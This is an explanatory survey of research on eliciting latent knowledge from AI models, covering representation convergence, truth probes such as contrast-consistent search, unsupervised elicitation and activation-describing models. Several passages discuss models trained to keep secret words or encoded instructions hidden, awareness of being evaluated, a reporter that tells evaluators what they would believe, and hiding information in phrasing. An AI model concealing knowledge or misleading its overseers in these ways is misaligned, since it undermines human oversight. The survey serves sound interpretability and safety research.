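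Language models that were better at predicting text tended to agree more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, meaning that on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched. Random neighbours would score about 0.01, so the agreement is well above chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a major difference. They also found only a very weak trend with centred kernel alignment, a measure that compares the distances between all the items instead of only the nearest ones.

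They supported the hypothesis with a mathematical argument about an idealised world made up of separate events. Some learners place two observations close together according to how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. The measure is pointwise mutual information,

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

If snow appears in 10% of scenes, skis in 2% and both in 1.5%, their pointwise mutual information is log₂ 7.5, or about 2.9 bits. If each event has exactly one picture and one caption, and no two events share either, these numbers are the same for pictures and text. Learners of this kind then learn the same pattern of similarities from either source.

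Huh and colleagues counted how often colours appear within a few pixels of each other in photographs and used the counts to arrange the colours by similarity. The result roughly matched both human colour perception and the arrangement they obtained from language models trained only on text. For colour at least, language models seem to learn from text a structure that is also present in the world.

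### Replications and criticisms

Work published in 2026 supports a weaker version of the hypothesis. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores merely because of their size. They corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores for randomly paired inputs. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about nearest neighbours remained. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise notes that a model's performance is linked to its similarity to other models only on the nearest-neighbour measure.

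*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that agreement also falls as the number of pictures grows. Among 1,000 pictures, the ten nearest to a terrier may be the other dogs. Among a million, all ten may be terriers, and the models have to agree on which ones. Vision and language models agree on broad categories almost as well as two models of the same kind do, but less well on the finer ordering within a category. Longer captions help only up to a point. The paper concludes that these scores measure "translation between two differently organized maps, not progress toward a common form".

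Researchers disagree about whether language models still align more closely with vision models as they improve. *Back into Plato's Cave* finds that this trend does not continue for recent models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that it does if the captions are clean and informative, which suggests that poor captions may explain part of the difference between the two results. But it also finds much weaker alignment between vision and language models than between models of the same kind.

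A reporter may need only a simple map between two networks, even if the networks are not converging on anything. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that simple linear maps can align representations of different kinds of data, but rejects the Platonic explanation. Huh and colleagues cite an experiment in which Jack Merullo and colleagues connected a vision model to a language model through a single linear map. The combined system could caption pictures and answer questions about them. This resembles the attached set-up, and it suggests that the map to ordinary visual concepts may be easier to learn than the worst-case arguments assume.

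The evidence is weakest in the cases that matter most for ELK. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect replica and nobody notices, the real diamond and the fake have the same picture and caption, which violates the condition in the mathematical argument. A vision model and a language model could agree completely about the replica's picture and caption, and both would group them with those of real diamonds.

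*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects the hypothesis to the disjunction problem in philosophy. An internal state that occurs in the presence of horses, and also of cows on a dark night, could mean "horse" or "horse or badly lit cow", and correlations alone can't determine which. Similarly, two networks would have the same similarity score whether the state they share means "diamond" or "diamond or convincing fake".

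## Probes that look for truth inside language models

A version of the disjunction problem also arises for truth inside a single language model. Suppose some part of a model responds to true statements. It might be tracking whether a statement is true, whether the speaker believes it, or whether people often write such things. These properties usually go together, so researchers need cases where they come apart:

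| Statement | True | The speaker believes it | Common in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher says that cats are mammals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A superstitious man says that breaking a mirror brings bad luck | No | Yes | Yes |
| A pupil who has done the sum says that 23 × 47 is 1,081 | Yes | Yes | No |
| A thief with the diamond in his bag says that it is still in the vault | No | No | No |

If a text-trained model has a feature for truth that is separate from its features for what people believe, a direct translator has to do little more than read that feature. Without it, a reporter can only read the features for what people believe, however well developers train the reporter.

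### Reading a property with a linear probe

The usual tool for finding such a feature is a linear probe, like the ones that read chess concepts from AlphaZero. It takes the activations φ(x) that a model computes for a text x and returns a probability,

p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights θ define a direction in the space of activations, and the probability rises as the activations move along it. Researchers choose θ and b to fit a set of labelled statements and leave the model itself unchanged.

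A linear probe is a very small reporter that only computes a weighted sum of the network's activations, so it can't work out for itself what a person would conclude from the SmartVault's footage. If a probe outputs the evaluator's mistaken beliefs, the network must have already computed most of them. A network trained on human text may well have done so, and training the probe on human labels doesn't make it less likely to output those beliefs.

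### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) to look for truth inside language models without using labels. CCS relies on the fact that either a statement or its negation is true, but not both. Burns and colleagues expected few other features of a language model to follow this rule.

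The method begins with a list of yes-or-no questions. Researchers write out each question twice, once with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". These two texts, x⁺ and x⁻, form a contrast pair. The researchers run the model on both and record the activations. The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations is that one follows "Yes" and the other "No", so they subtract the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activations from every "No" text. They then train a linear probe to minimise the average of

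[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, rewards it for giving at least one of the two texts a low probability. A few values show how the terms work together:

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
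|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To answer a question, the method averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). In the first row this gives 0.85, which counts as "yes".

The last two rows have the same loss but opposite answers. The method can therefore sort statements into two groups, but it can't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues suggested using statements joined with "and" to resolve this, but in their tests they chose the assignment with the higher accuracy. That choice uses some information from the labels and means no probe could score below 50%.

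Burns and colleagues compared CCS with zero-shot answers, found by asking the model directly and taking the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. They adjusted the threshold so that the model gave each answer half the time. Over ten data sets, including film reviews, common-sense questions and reading comprehension, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the adjusted zero-shot answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. These averages cover five models. The researchers left out a sixth because it had been trained on nine of the ten data sets, including some of the test examples.

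The average gain of 4 points is uneven across models. T5 improved by 12.7 points, while RoBERTa got 2.2 points worse. Without T5, the average gain would be less than 2 points. The method did make accuracy depend less on the question's wording, roughly halving the spread between wordings.

If a probe only finds the answer a model is about to give, its accuracy should fall when the model's answers get worse. Burns and colleagues tested this by starting the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions, expecting the model to continue the pattern. In UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, this lowered zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the CCS probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe had evidently found something other than the most likely next word. But the misleading examples did not affect most of the other models, so this result depends on one model.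 People can also answer these questions, so the probe could have found either truth or informed human opinion.

### How many features behave like truth

A feature for human opinion would also satisfy the consistency condition, because people who think cats are mammals reject the statement that cats are not mammals. Burns has argued that this ambiguity is manageable because a network is likely to compute a feature regularly only if it often helps with prediction. Knowing whether a statement is true should often help, as should knowing whether people would think it true. Knowing whether Bill Gates would think it true helps only in documents that involve him. A very capable language model should therefore have just a few truth-like features, mainly its own view and the human view. If researchers could list them all, they would need one bit of information to choose between two features, and only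 ten bits to choose among 1,024.

The model's own view might also be recognisable without labels. On questions that no human can answer, a feature for human opinion should stay close to 50%, while a feature for a more knowledgeable model's own view could be much closer to 0% or 100%. The SmartVault is a harder case because the people who watch the altered footage are confident that the diamond is there. Other questions could still supply the missing bit, provided that the direction chosen on those questions also represents the model's own view about the vault.

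One objection is that features can combine. Suppose a model represents people's beliefs as 20 independent groups of claims, such as claims about vaccines or about ghosts. A direction that follows the accepted view in some groups and reverses it in others is just as consistent under negation as one that follows it in all of them. There are 2²⁰ such directions, about a million. Farquhar and colleagues also reject the premise that truth-like features are few, because representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text.

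Under either objection, the amount of information needed is still small. Choosing among a million directions takes 20 bits, and choosing among a thousand different believers takes only ten. Finding data that supplies those bits is harder. A correct human label fits the model's view and the human view equally well, and a mistaken one favours the human view, so even a million such labels might not provide the ten bits needed to pick out the model's view.

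### A loss that any feature can satisfy

Farquhar and colleagues also proved that a probe can reach zero CCS loss without tracking truth. For example, a probe could answer "yes" to every question with an even number of letters and "no" to the rest. If h is 1 when the number of letters is even and 0 when it is odd, this probe has p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. It is perfectly consistent and perfectly confident, so its loss is zero. The same is true for any other yes-or-no property of the questions.

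A second theorem covers probes that give probabilities between 0 and 1. For any such probe, replacing both probabilities with one minus their value on any chosen questions reverses the answers to those questions without changing the loss. So for every possible pattern of answers, some probe has the same loss as the original. The theorem requires a small correction to the loss, because in the original version, changing 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.8 reduces the confidence loss from 0.04 to 0.01, even though it only reverses the answer.

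The theorems do not show that a linear probe can express every such property, or that training would find it. A linear probe may be unable to express a property that the network never computes, such as the number of letters in a question. But the theorems do mean that low loss alone is not a sign of truth. The feature the method finds depends on what is prominent in the activations.

Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to film reviews that CCS was supposed to sort into positive and negative. In one experiment, they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and in many runs CCS sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word instead. Both members of a contrast pair contain the same added word, so the probe must have used the combination of word and answer, for example by giving high scores to "Banana"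 with "negative" and to "Shed" with "positive".

A more realistic experiment used an opinion as the distraction. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and stated her opinion of the review, which was again chosen at random. With Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion weights, the probes predicted Alice's opinion and classified the review poorly. With an instruction-tuned model, the result was as clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

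Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may have detected repeated words rather than a representation of Alice's belief. If Alice thinks the review is positive, the text ending in "positive" contains that word twice, while the text ending in "negative" contains both words. A feature for repeated words would therefore produce the same result.

Another of their experiments mostly avoids this problem. In a few examples, Alice classified short texts by topic, and she was correct except when the topic was a company. She then gave the wrong topic and explained that she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, where she had not yet answered, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give. The rest, which differed only in their random starting weights, gave the correct topic. But Alice gives wrong answers on purpose, so the probes that matched her tracked what she would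 say, which is also the likely next text, and not necessarily what she believed.

These experiments show that the method does not isolate truth, but they are not evidence that the truth is missing from the activations. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted the activations, the largest division was between Alice's two opinions, but within each group the positive and negative reviews still tended to separate. The activations contained both Alice's opinion and the review's sentiment, and the method found the opinion, which was more prominent.

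The consistency loss also seems to have contributed little to the original results. Scott Emmons pointed out that principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction along which data vary most, did about 97–98% as well as CCS in Burns and colleagues' own experiments. PCA was applied to the differences within contrast pairs and ignores consistency. Both methods probably work mainly because each question is written with both answers, which makes whatever distinguishes the answers stand out, and on an easy question that is often truth.

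### Knowledge that persists when the speaker is wrong

Another way to find out what a probe reads is to build a model whose answers are wrong in a known way. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 data sets to make 96 "quirky" models. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice, and to follow a rule that produced systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. With Bob in the prompt, for example, models accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high, or called a review positive if it contained any word from a list of 2,000 positive ones.

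They then trained probes on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the answer the model was about to give were the same, so a probe could learn either. The two differed on Bob's prompts, so the probe's scores there showed which one it had learned.

The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true example a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because a probe may fall short for many reasons, they also calculated how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

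gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained with correct labels on Alice's prompts.

Probe results depended heavily on the layer. Probes on early layers detected little. Probes on middle layers usually still gave the correct answer on Bob's prompts, while probes on later layers sometimes switched to Bob's answer. This pattern fits a network that first computes the correct answer and then adapts it to the speaker. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe performed nearly as well as the best one on the kind of data it was trained on. Choosing this layer requires no examples from Bob, so developers could do it without knowing when their model errs.

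The best type of probe, trained with labels on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap when moved from Alice's prompts to Bob's. In a stricter test, the researchers trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe still recovered 75% of the gap on average, with an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. Its results varied widely by task, with 92% recovered for the sentiment of reviews but only 40% for a set of science questions.

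CCS recovered 54% in the stricter test, but only 15% when Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the data. Training on all the data should have helped, because CCS needs no labels and can therefore learn from every question, including Bob's hard ones. CCS rarely picked up Bob's answers, which was more useful, and Mallen and colleagues suggest giving supervised probes the same tendency.

These results count against the strict view that a text-trained network contains only the beliefs of whoever is speaking. They are especially striking when the prompt asked for the speaker's opinion. One data set asked whether Bob thinks a city is in the northern hemisphere, and Bob's rule was to say yes if the city lay east of Greenwich. The model's answer could be read as an accurate report of Bob's opinion. The best probe still recovered 92% of the gap for the city's actual hemisphere, so that fact was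 available inside the model even though neither the question nor the expected answer called for it.

### What planted errors leave out

Bob's errors differ from ordinary human errors in ways that probably make the correct answer easier for a probe to find. Each model learned the relevant facts in pretraining, and fine-tuning then added Bob's rule. Fine-tuning also rewarded correct answers to hard questions whenever Alice's name appeared, which favored keeping the computation that produces them. If nearly everyone who wrote the training text shared a misconception, the model would learn it in pretraining, from the same documents as everything else, and might never form a separate representation of the fact.

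A name in the prompt also signaled exactly when the model should make mistakes, but no similar cue marks when an evaluator overlooks an altered camera. Some results depended on consistent prompt wording. When Mallen and colleagues varied the wording of the questions for one model, average recovery across all their probing methods fell from 63% to 41%, though the best supervised probes lost little.

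The most serious limitation is that the experiment cannot distinguish truth from expert opinion. The researchers had to know the correct answer to every question to score the probes, so the correct answer was always also what a well-informed person would say. Probes on a model that had a feature for expert opinion and none for truth would produce the same 89%. The experiment separates knowledge from the opinion of one poorly informed speaker, but a human simulator could imitate a much better informed speaker.

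### True in the story, or believed by a character

Mallen and colleagues looked for truth but did not try to read Bob's belief separately. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for both truth and a character's belief. They used Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, and short stories about people who may miss an important event. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a co-worker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The researchers followed each version with a statement about what the pitcher contains. They then trained two sets of linear probes on the model's activations, one to predict whether the statement was true and the other to predict whether Noor believed it.

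Probes could read the truth from many places in the network, especially the middle layers. In most places they did no better than chance at reading Noor's belief, but in a group of places in the middle layers they were over 80% accurate. It makes sense that her belief was harder to read, since the pitcher contains almond milk in both versions, but what she believes also depends on whether she saw the swap.

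Zhu and colleagues then changed the activations to see whether the model used these features. When Noor had missed the swap, the unmodified model correctly answered what she believed only 33% of the time, and most of its wrong answers gave the actual contents of the pitcher. Pushing the activations in random directions made no difference. Pushing them in the direction for "Noor believes it and it is false" raised accuracy to 66%, but lowered accuracy on stories where she saw the swap from 95% to 85%. The model had information about her belief, but that information had too little influence on its answers.

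This is direct evidence that a language model can represent a fact separately from a person's mistaken belief about it. In this model, the fact was also easier to find than the belief, which slightly favours the translation reading. That advantage may not last as models improve. In the same test, GPT-4 correctly identified the character's belief 98% of the time when the character had missed the event. A model this good at working out what an observer has missed already has much of what a human simulator needs.

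The title's phrase "beliefs of self" overstates what the experiment shows. The narrator tells the reader about the swap, so the "true" statement is the one that matches the narrator's account. The model can identify it by relying on that account, whether or not it has its own beliefs about the world. Text by an author who was mistaken about something outside the story would be a better test, but only if the researchers knew the truth.

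### Labels that predict one another

Researchers have more recently returned to finding labels without human help, but they use a model's predictions instead of a probe. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a 2025 research summary by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes a method called internal coherence maximization. It searches for a set of true-or-false labels in which the model can predict each label from the others and no labels contradict one another. For example, if two solutions to a sum give different results, the method can't label both correct.

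The full paper, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), includes a version of its method for large data sets. The model first labels every example by itself, and a program resolves contradictions by choosing the most probable consistent labels. The program then splits the examples into several groups. For each group, it trains a copy of the model on the other groups' labels, uses that copy to relabel the group, and removes any new contradictions. It then trains the model itself on the updated labels and repeats the process for several rounds, each starting with a new split. Related examples are kept in the same group so that a copy isn't trained on examples that reveal the answers to those it will relabel.

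Wen and colleagues report that training a model on labels it generated itself worked about as well as training on human labels in three tasks: recognising common misconceptions with TruthfulQA, checking solutions to school mathematics problems, and judging which replies are more helpful. They also used this method to train a chat assistant from the base version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the assistant did better than one trained in a similar way with human supervision.

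The TruthfulQA result is the most relevant to the choice between truth and common opinion. Many people answer TruthfulQA's questions wrongly, so a model that gathered the most popular answers into a coherent set should do badly. The model must have found something closer to informed opinion, but that was available in the training text, since people have written at length about why the popular answers are wrong.

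*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) helps explain why the method works and where it could go wrong. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood that a pretrained model assigns to a set of behaviours. Less likely sets take more bits to describe. For example, a set of labels with a probability of one in 2³⁰ takes 30 bits. Maximising coherence therefore means choosing the labels with the shortest description given the pretrained model. The same comparison of description lengths favoured one reporter or the other in fine-tuning, but here it is made without an evaluator's labels. This avoids the evaluator's particular mistakes, but it does not make "true" a shorter description than "what informed people think".

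### Where the methods fail

Developers would want to use these methods on questions that people can't check, which differ from ordinary test questions in several ways. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built data sets that have some of these differences. They tested CCS, PCA and a relative of Wen and colleagues' method that needs less compute on base versions of Llama 3.1. They also tested easy-to-hard training, in which a probe learns from labelled easy statements (here, comparisons between numbers) in the hope that it will also work on harder ones.

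| What they changed | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Added a professor's opinion that was right only by chance | Pairs of solutions to mathematics problems | Most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy |
| Added punctuation to one of the solutions | The same pairs | Most methods stayed within 5 points |
| Changed the tense of one of the solutions | The same pairs | Most methods stayed within 2 points |
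| Asked for factual correctness where political leaning also varied | Political statements from a fact-checking site | Nearly all methods matched political leaning better than correctness |
| Trained on sets with 99% or 100% safe examples | Computer commands, some of them malicious | No method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 except easy-to-hard training on the larger model, with 0.87 |

The professor's opinion has the same role as Alice's in the earlier experiments, but here it also misled methods that use the model's predictions. The results on political statements are more worrying because the researchers did not introduce the distraction themselves. They asked whether each statement was correct, and the methods still mostly sorted the statements by political side. One might expect this from a network trained to predict text, since a writer's politics affects many more later words than the accuracy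 of one statement does. Combining the predictions of many PCA probes helped with this data set, but no combination the researchers tried was reliable across all their tests.

The unbalanced sets expose a weakness in the normalisation step of CCS. If every solution in the training set is correct, every "true" text is right and every "false" text is wrong. Subtracting the averages is meant to remove the effect of the final word, but here it also removes much of the information about correctness. As expected, CCS and PCA did worse on mathematics when all the training solutions were correct. They did about as well as usual when all were incorrect, which the same reasoning does not explain.

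Easy-to-hard training avoids this problem because it never uses the unbalanced set, but its success depended on the model. With the smaller, 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, its AUROC on the commands was only 0.67. CCS could reach 0.75 with that model if half of the training commands were malicious, so the model contained some of the relevant information that the probe trained on easy statements had missed.

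Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to be done, which have no agreed answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and give the political claims scores near the middle. Several methods ranked the mathematics solutions well, with AUROCs above 0.8, but none was much more confident about them than about the political claims. Their measure of relative confidence is 50% when the scores for both kinds of question have the same distribution and approaches 100% when only the mathematics scores vary. Every method that used no labels for the task scored below 60%. A probe's confidence therefore may not mean that the model knows anything, which is a problem for the proposal to recognise a model's own view by its confidence on questions that people can't answer.

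## Language models trained to describe another network's activations

A linear probe gives one number for one property that researchers chose in advance, whereas the SmartVault's reporter was supposed to answer any question in words. Researchers have since built something close to such a reporter by inserting the activations of one language model, the target, into a second language model, the describer, and training the describer to answer questions about them.

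This is an easy version of the attached set-up because the describer usually starts as a copy of the target, so it already has the target's vocabulary and represents things in much the same way. The map from activations to words should therefore be far shorter than for a video network. But the describer also starts with nearly all the information stored in the target, so it is hard to tell whether an answer came from the activations at all.

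### LatentQA

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced the first version of this training. Each example begins with an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and an ordinary message, such as "What color is the sky?" OpenAI's o1 wrote a reply that follows the instruction, then questions and answers about the reply, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate." The researchers ran the target, an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, on the text and recorded its activations at layer 15. They inserted these activations at the bottom of the describer, added a question, and trained the describer to give o1's answer.

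If the describer always received the activations from the instruction, it could learn to copy the instruction's words out of them. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues supplied only the activations from the text after the instruction in some examples. The target reads the instruction before the message, so its activations on the question about the sky still carry some information about the pirate persona. The full data set has 16,732 examples, of which 8,703 concern information supplied in the prompt, 4,670 concern goals and 3,359 concern personas.

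In one test, the describer received activations from a phrase that mentions a subject, such as LeBron James, and had to give a fact about it, such as his sport. Averaged over six kinds of fact, it was right about 70% of the time, compared with 38% for linear probes and 32% for Patchscopes, an earlier method that inserts activations into an untrained copy of the model. In another test, the target had a hidden instruction to pretend to be a particular scientist. The describer received only the activations from the user's messages, yet it led to the right scientist 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4 did from reading the messages and the replies. The difference was 2.7 points when the list of people was more varied and easier to tell apart.

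The scientist test shows that a describer can recover something missing from the visible conversation, but in this case it was an instruction in the target's input. The training labels also describe only text that o1 was given, so training never required the describer to report something that the target had worked out and o1 had not. Pan and colleagues add that the describer may learn to invent answers, because nobody knows for certain what the activations contain. They also warn that a model may use a concept differently from people, which more data of this kind would not correct.

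### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained describers on about a million examples of more varied tasks. The describer's prompt contains a row of placeholder tokens and then a question. After the describer's second layer, the researchers add one target activation vᵢ to the describer's own activation hᵢ at each placeholder:

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖.

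The fraction keeps only the direction of the target's activation, and the factor ‖hᵢ‖ scales it to the length of the activation already there. The same describer can therefore take activations from different layers, or the difference between two models' activations, without adjustment.

The training combined Pan and colleagues' data with yes-or-no questions about texts (such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true) and a task that needs no labels. In this task, which made up roughly 60% of the examples, the describer receives activations from a stretch of text and predicts up to 20 tokens just before or after it. Training takes about ten hours on a single high-end chip for a target with 8 billion weights. This small amount of compute fits the idea that the map between a model and its copy is short.

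Karvonen and colleagues then tested the describers on facts that were in neither the prompt nor the describer. They fine-tuned copies of the target to learn something new, but trained the describer only on activations from the original. In one test, 20 models had each learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever stating it. The describer named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses activations. In a test with encoded instructions that the target followed but would not reveal, the describer scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. Simpler methods sometimes did better. In one of the three tests of secrets, starting the user's message with words like "The secret is" and letting the model finish it worked better than using the describer.

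Another test used 100 fictional people. The target learned each person's country and favourite food, drink, sport, music and board game from 500 invented biographies and interviews. The target was then given only "My name is" followed by a person's name. For the open-weight models, the describer gave the right attribute about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 35%. These scores are low, but the targets' own knowledge was inconsistent. They answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

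The researchers also gave the describer the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's on the same prompt. Subtracting removes most of the prompt's contribution, so recovering the prompt helps little. The describer could still help an auditing program work out, from harmless prompts, that a model had been trained on risky financial advice. The describer did about as well as a method designed for such comparisons.

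### Answers that need no activations

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged if one can get it only by inspecting a model's internal states, and not by prompting. They repeated the test of facts about subjects like LeBron James, and also gave an ordinary copy of the model the text and the question without any activations. With Llama 3, the describer and the text-only model both averaged 64%. With Ministral, another model of similar size, the describer averaged 61% and the text-only model 68%. The describer's large lead over linear probes in this test is therefore weak evidence that it reads the facts from the activations, since it needs to identify only the subject and can supply the fact itself.

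They next checked whether activations contain enough of the text for this. They trained a model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from activations, then passed its reconstructions to a language model that received no activations. This two-step shortcut, which researchers call text inversion, mostly matched the describer when given all the activations from one layer. On questions about currencies, for example, it scored 82% and the describer 79%.

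Li and colleagues also devised the test with fictional people that Karvonen and colleagues later adapted. It has three versions. In the first, the attributes fit the name; for example, someone with a typically Brazilian name comes from Brazil. The second shuffles the attributes among the people. The third uses invented people and invented attributes, so the describer has seen neither before. The table gives the accuracy of the describer trained on Pan and colleagues' data, with Llama 3 as the target.

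| Attribute | Fits the name | Shuffled | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite food | 19% | 3% | 0% |
| Favourite music | 33% | 6% | 0% |
| Favourite sport | 29% | 8% | 0% |
| Favourite board game | 42% | 1% | 0% |

The target had learned the facts in the same way in each version, so shuffling should have made little difference if the describer had been reading them from the target's activations. But when Li and colleagues scored the answers about the shuffled people against the original attributes, accuracy went up. The describer was more likely to give the attribute that a person's name suggested than the one the target had learned.

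The facts were at least partly present in the activations. In a larger version of the invented test, with up to ten possible answers per attribute, linear probes averaged 25%, compared with 10% for guessing. The describer scored zero, even after the researchers had taught it the invented facts as well. Reliance on its own knowledge does not easily explain this last result, because a describer that knew the facts and recovered the name could have answered from memory. The describer may also have had other weaknesses.

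This is a small-scale version of the concern about the human simulator. The labels reward correct answers, which the describer can produce in two ways. It can read the target's conclusion from the activations, or it can recover the target's input text from them and work out the answer itself. The SmartVault's human simulator does the second, with footage instead of text. But nothing in these experiments suggests that the describer models an evaluator, so it is closer to the reporter that does its own reasoning.

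Pretraining on human text makes this shortcut easy because it teaches the describer which facts usually go together, knowledge that a linear probe lacks. The training tasks probably encourage the shortcut too. Most of an Activation Oracle's training consists of a single task, and half of that task is predicting the tokens that came before a set of activations, which directly rewards text inversion.

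Karvonen and colleagues used the shuffled version of the test, so stereotypes can't explain their 14% and 35% results. Their describers must have extracted some of these facts from the activations. The broader training may be the reason, but Karvonen and colleagues also used other models and took activations from different layers.

### Telling reading from guessing

A describer copied from the target will tend to draw the same conclusions from the same text, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that the describer reads the target's conclusions from its activations. A good test makes their conclusions differ, most clearly by using a target that has reached a conclusion that contradicts the visible text. Suppose researchers fine-tune a target on evidence that a museum's diamond is a replica, then give it a guidebook that describes the diamond as real. A describer that reads the target's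 conclusion should output "replica" for this target and "real" for one that was never trained on the evidence. A describer that recovers the guidebook's text from the activations and reasons from it would output "real" for both.

The shuffled people come close to this, because the name suggests one answer and the target has learned another. The secret words are a weaker test in this respect, because the text omits them but doesn't suggest a wrong answer.

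In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to make guessing less useful in training. They thought many of Pan and colleagues' questions asked for details that are hard to retrieve from the activations, which may teach the describer to guess. They had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, split the target's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part, such as what approach the target will try next. The question was meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from its activations. Replacing Pan and colleagues' data with these questions raised the chance-adjusted score on a new set of tests from 0.244 to 0.310. Further changes, such as supplying activations from five neighbouring layers, raised it to 0.435.

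A describer may be able to guess the answers even to these questions. Because it is a copy of the target, it could recover the first part of the reasoning and then often continue it as the target would. Bauer and colleagues still found frequent hallucinations, and describers given extra training on a set of harder tasks consistently failed to beat linear probes.

Sampling ten answers and keeping one only if at least eight agreed filtered out many wrong answers. For the secret words, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left an answer in only 19.4% of cases. The filter works because wrong guesses about a secret word vary. If a name strongly suggests the wrong country, however, the describer might give that country all ten times, and the filter would keep it.

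A describer's stated confidence is not much help either. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that a describer's activations contain a signal of whether its answer is correct, but its stated confidence hardly reflects that signal. Others had found the same problem in ordinary language models. A describer can also fail to mention something that is plainly there. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines fine-tuned describers with blind spots for particular concepts, and separates whether a concept is present in an activation from whether the describer can put it into words. A "no" from a describer is therefore poor evidence that the target lacks the concept.

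Researchers already use describers on questions whose answers nobody can check. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) inserts activations from three depths of a target model into a describer and asks, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" The researchers try the two options in both orders, in case the describer favours the last one. This removes one source of error but does not rule out text inversion, in which the describer recovers the prompt from the activations. If the prompt looks like a test, the describer could then answer "evaluation" whatever the target has concluded.

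### A describer trained without questions

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, dispensed with labelled questions in the main part of their training. One model writes an explanation z of an activation h, and a second model, the reconstructor R, sees only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the average of

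‖h − R(z)‖²

as small as possible. A similar proposal in the Alignment Research Center's contest met the objection that a reporter could hide information in its phrasing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the explanations seem to rely mostly on their ordinary meaning.

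Both models first learned from summaries of the input text written by Claude Opus 4.5. The reconstructions typically accounted for 30–40% of the variation in the activations after this stage and 60–80% after the main training, so the explanations evidently came to include more of what the activations contain. But the loss doesn't favour explanations that describe the target's conclusions over ones that repeat its input text. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the target's early and middle layers, so if an explanation quoted the whole input, the reconstructor could in principle recompute the activation from the quotation.

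The explanations also contain many false statements, and training did not make these rarer. Statements about a text's general theme were right more often than statements about its details. For example, one explanation for a text about Korean historical records named a famous chronicle that the text did not mention. We would expect this pattern if the model decodes the theme from the activations and guesses the details.

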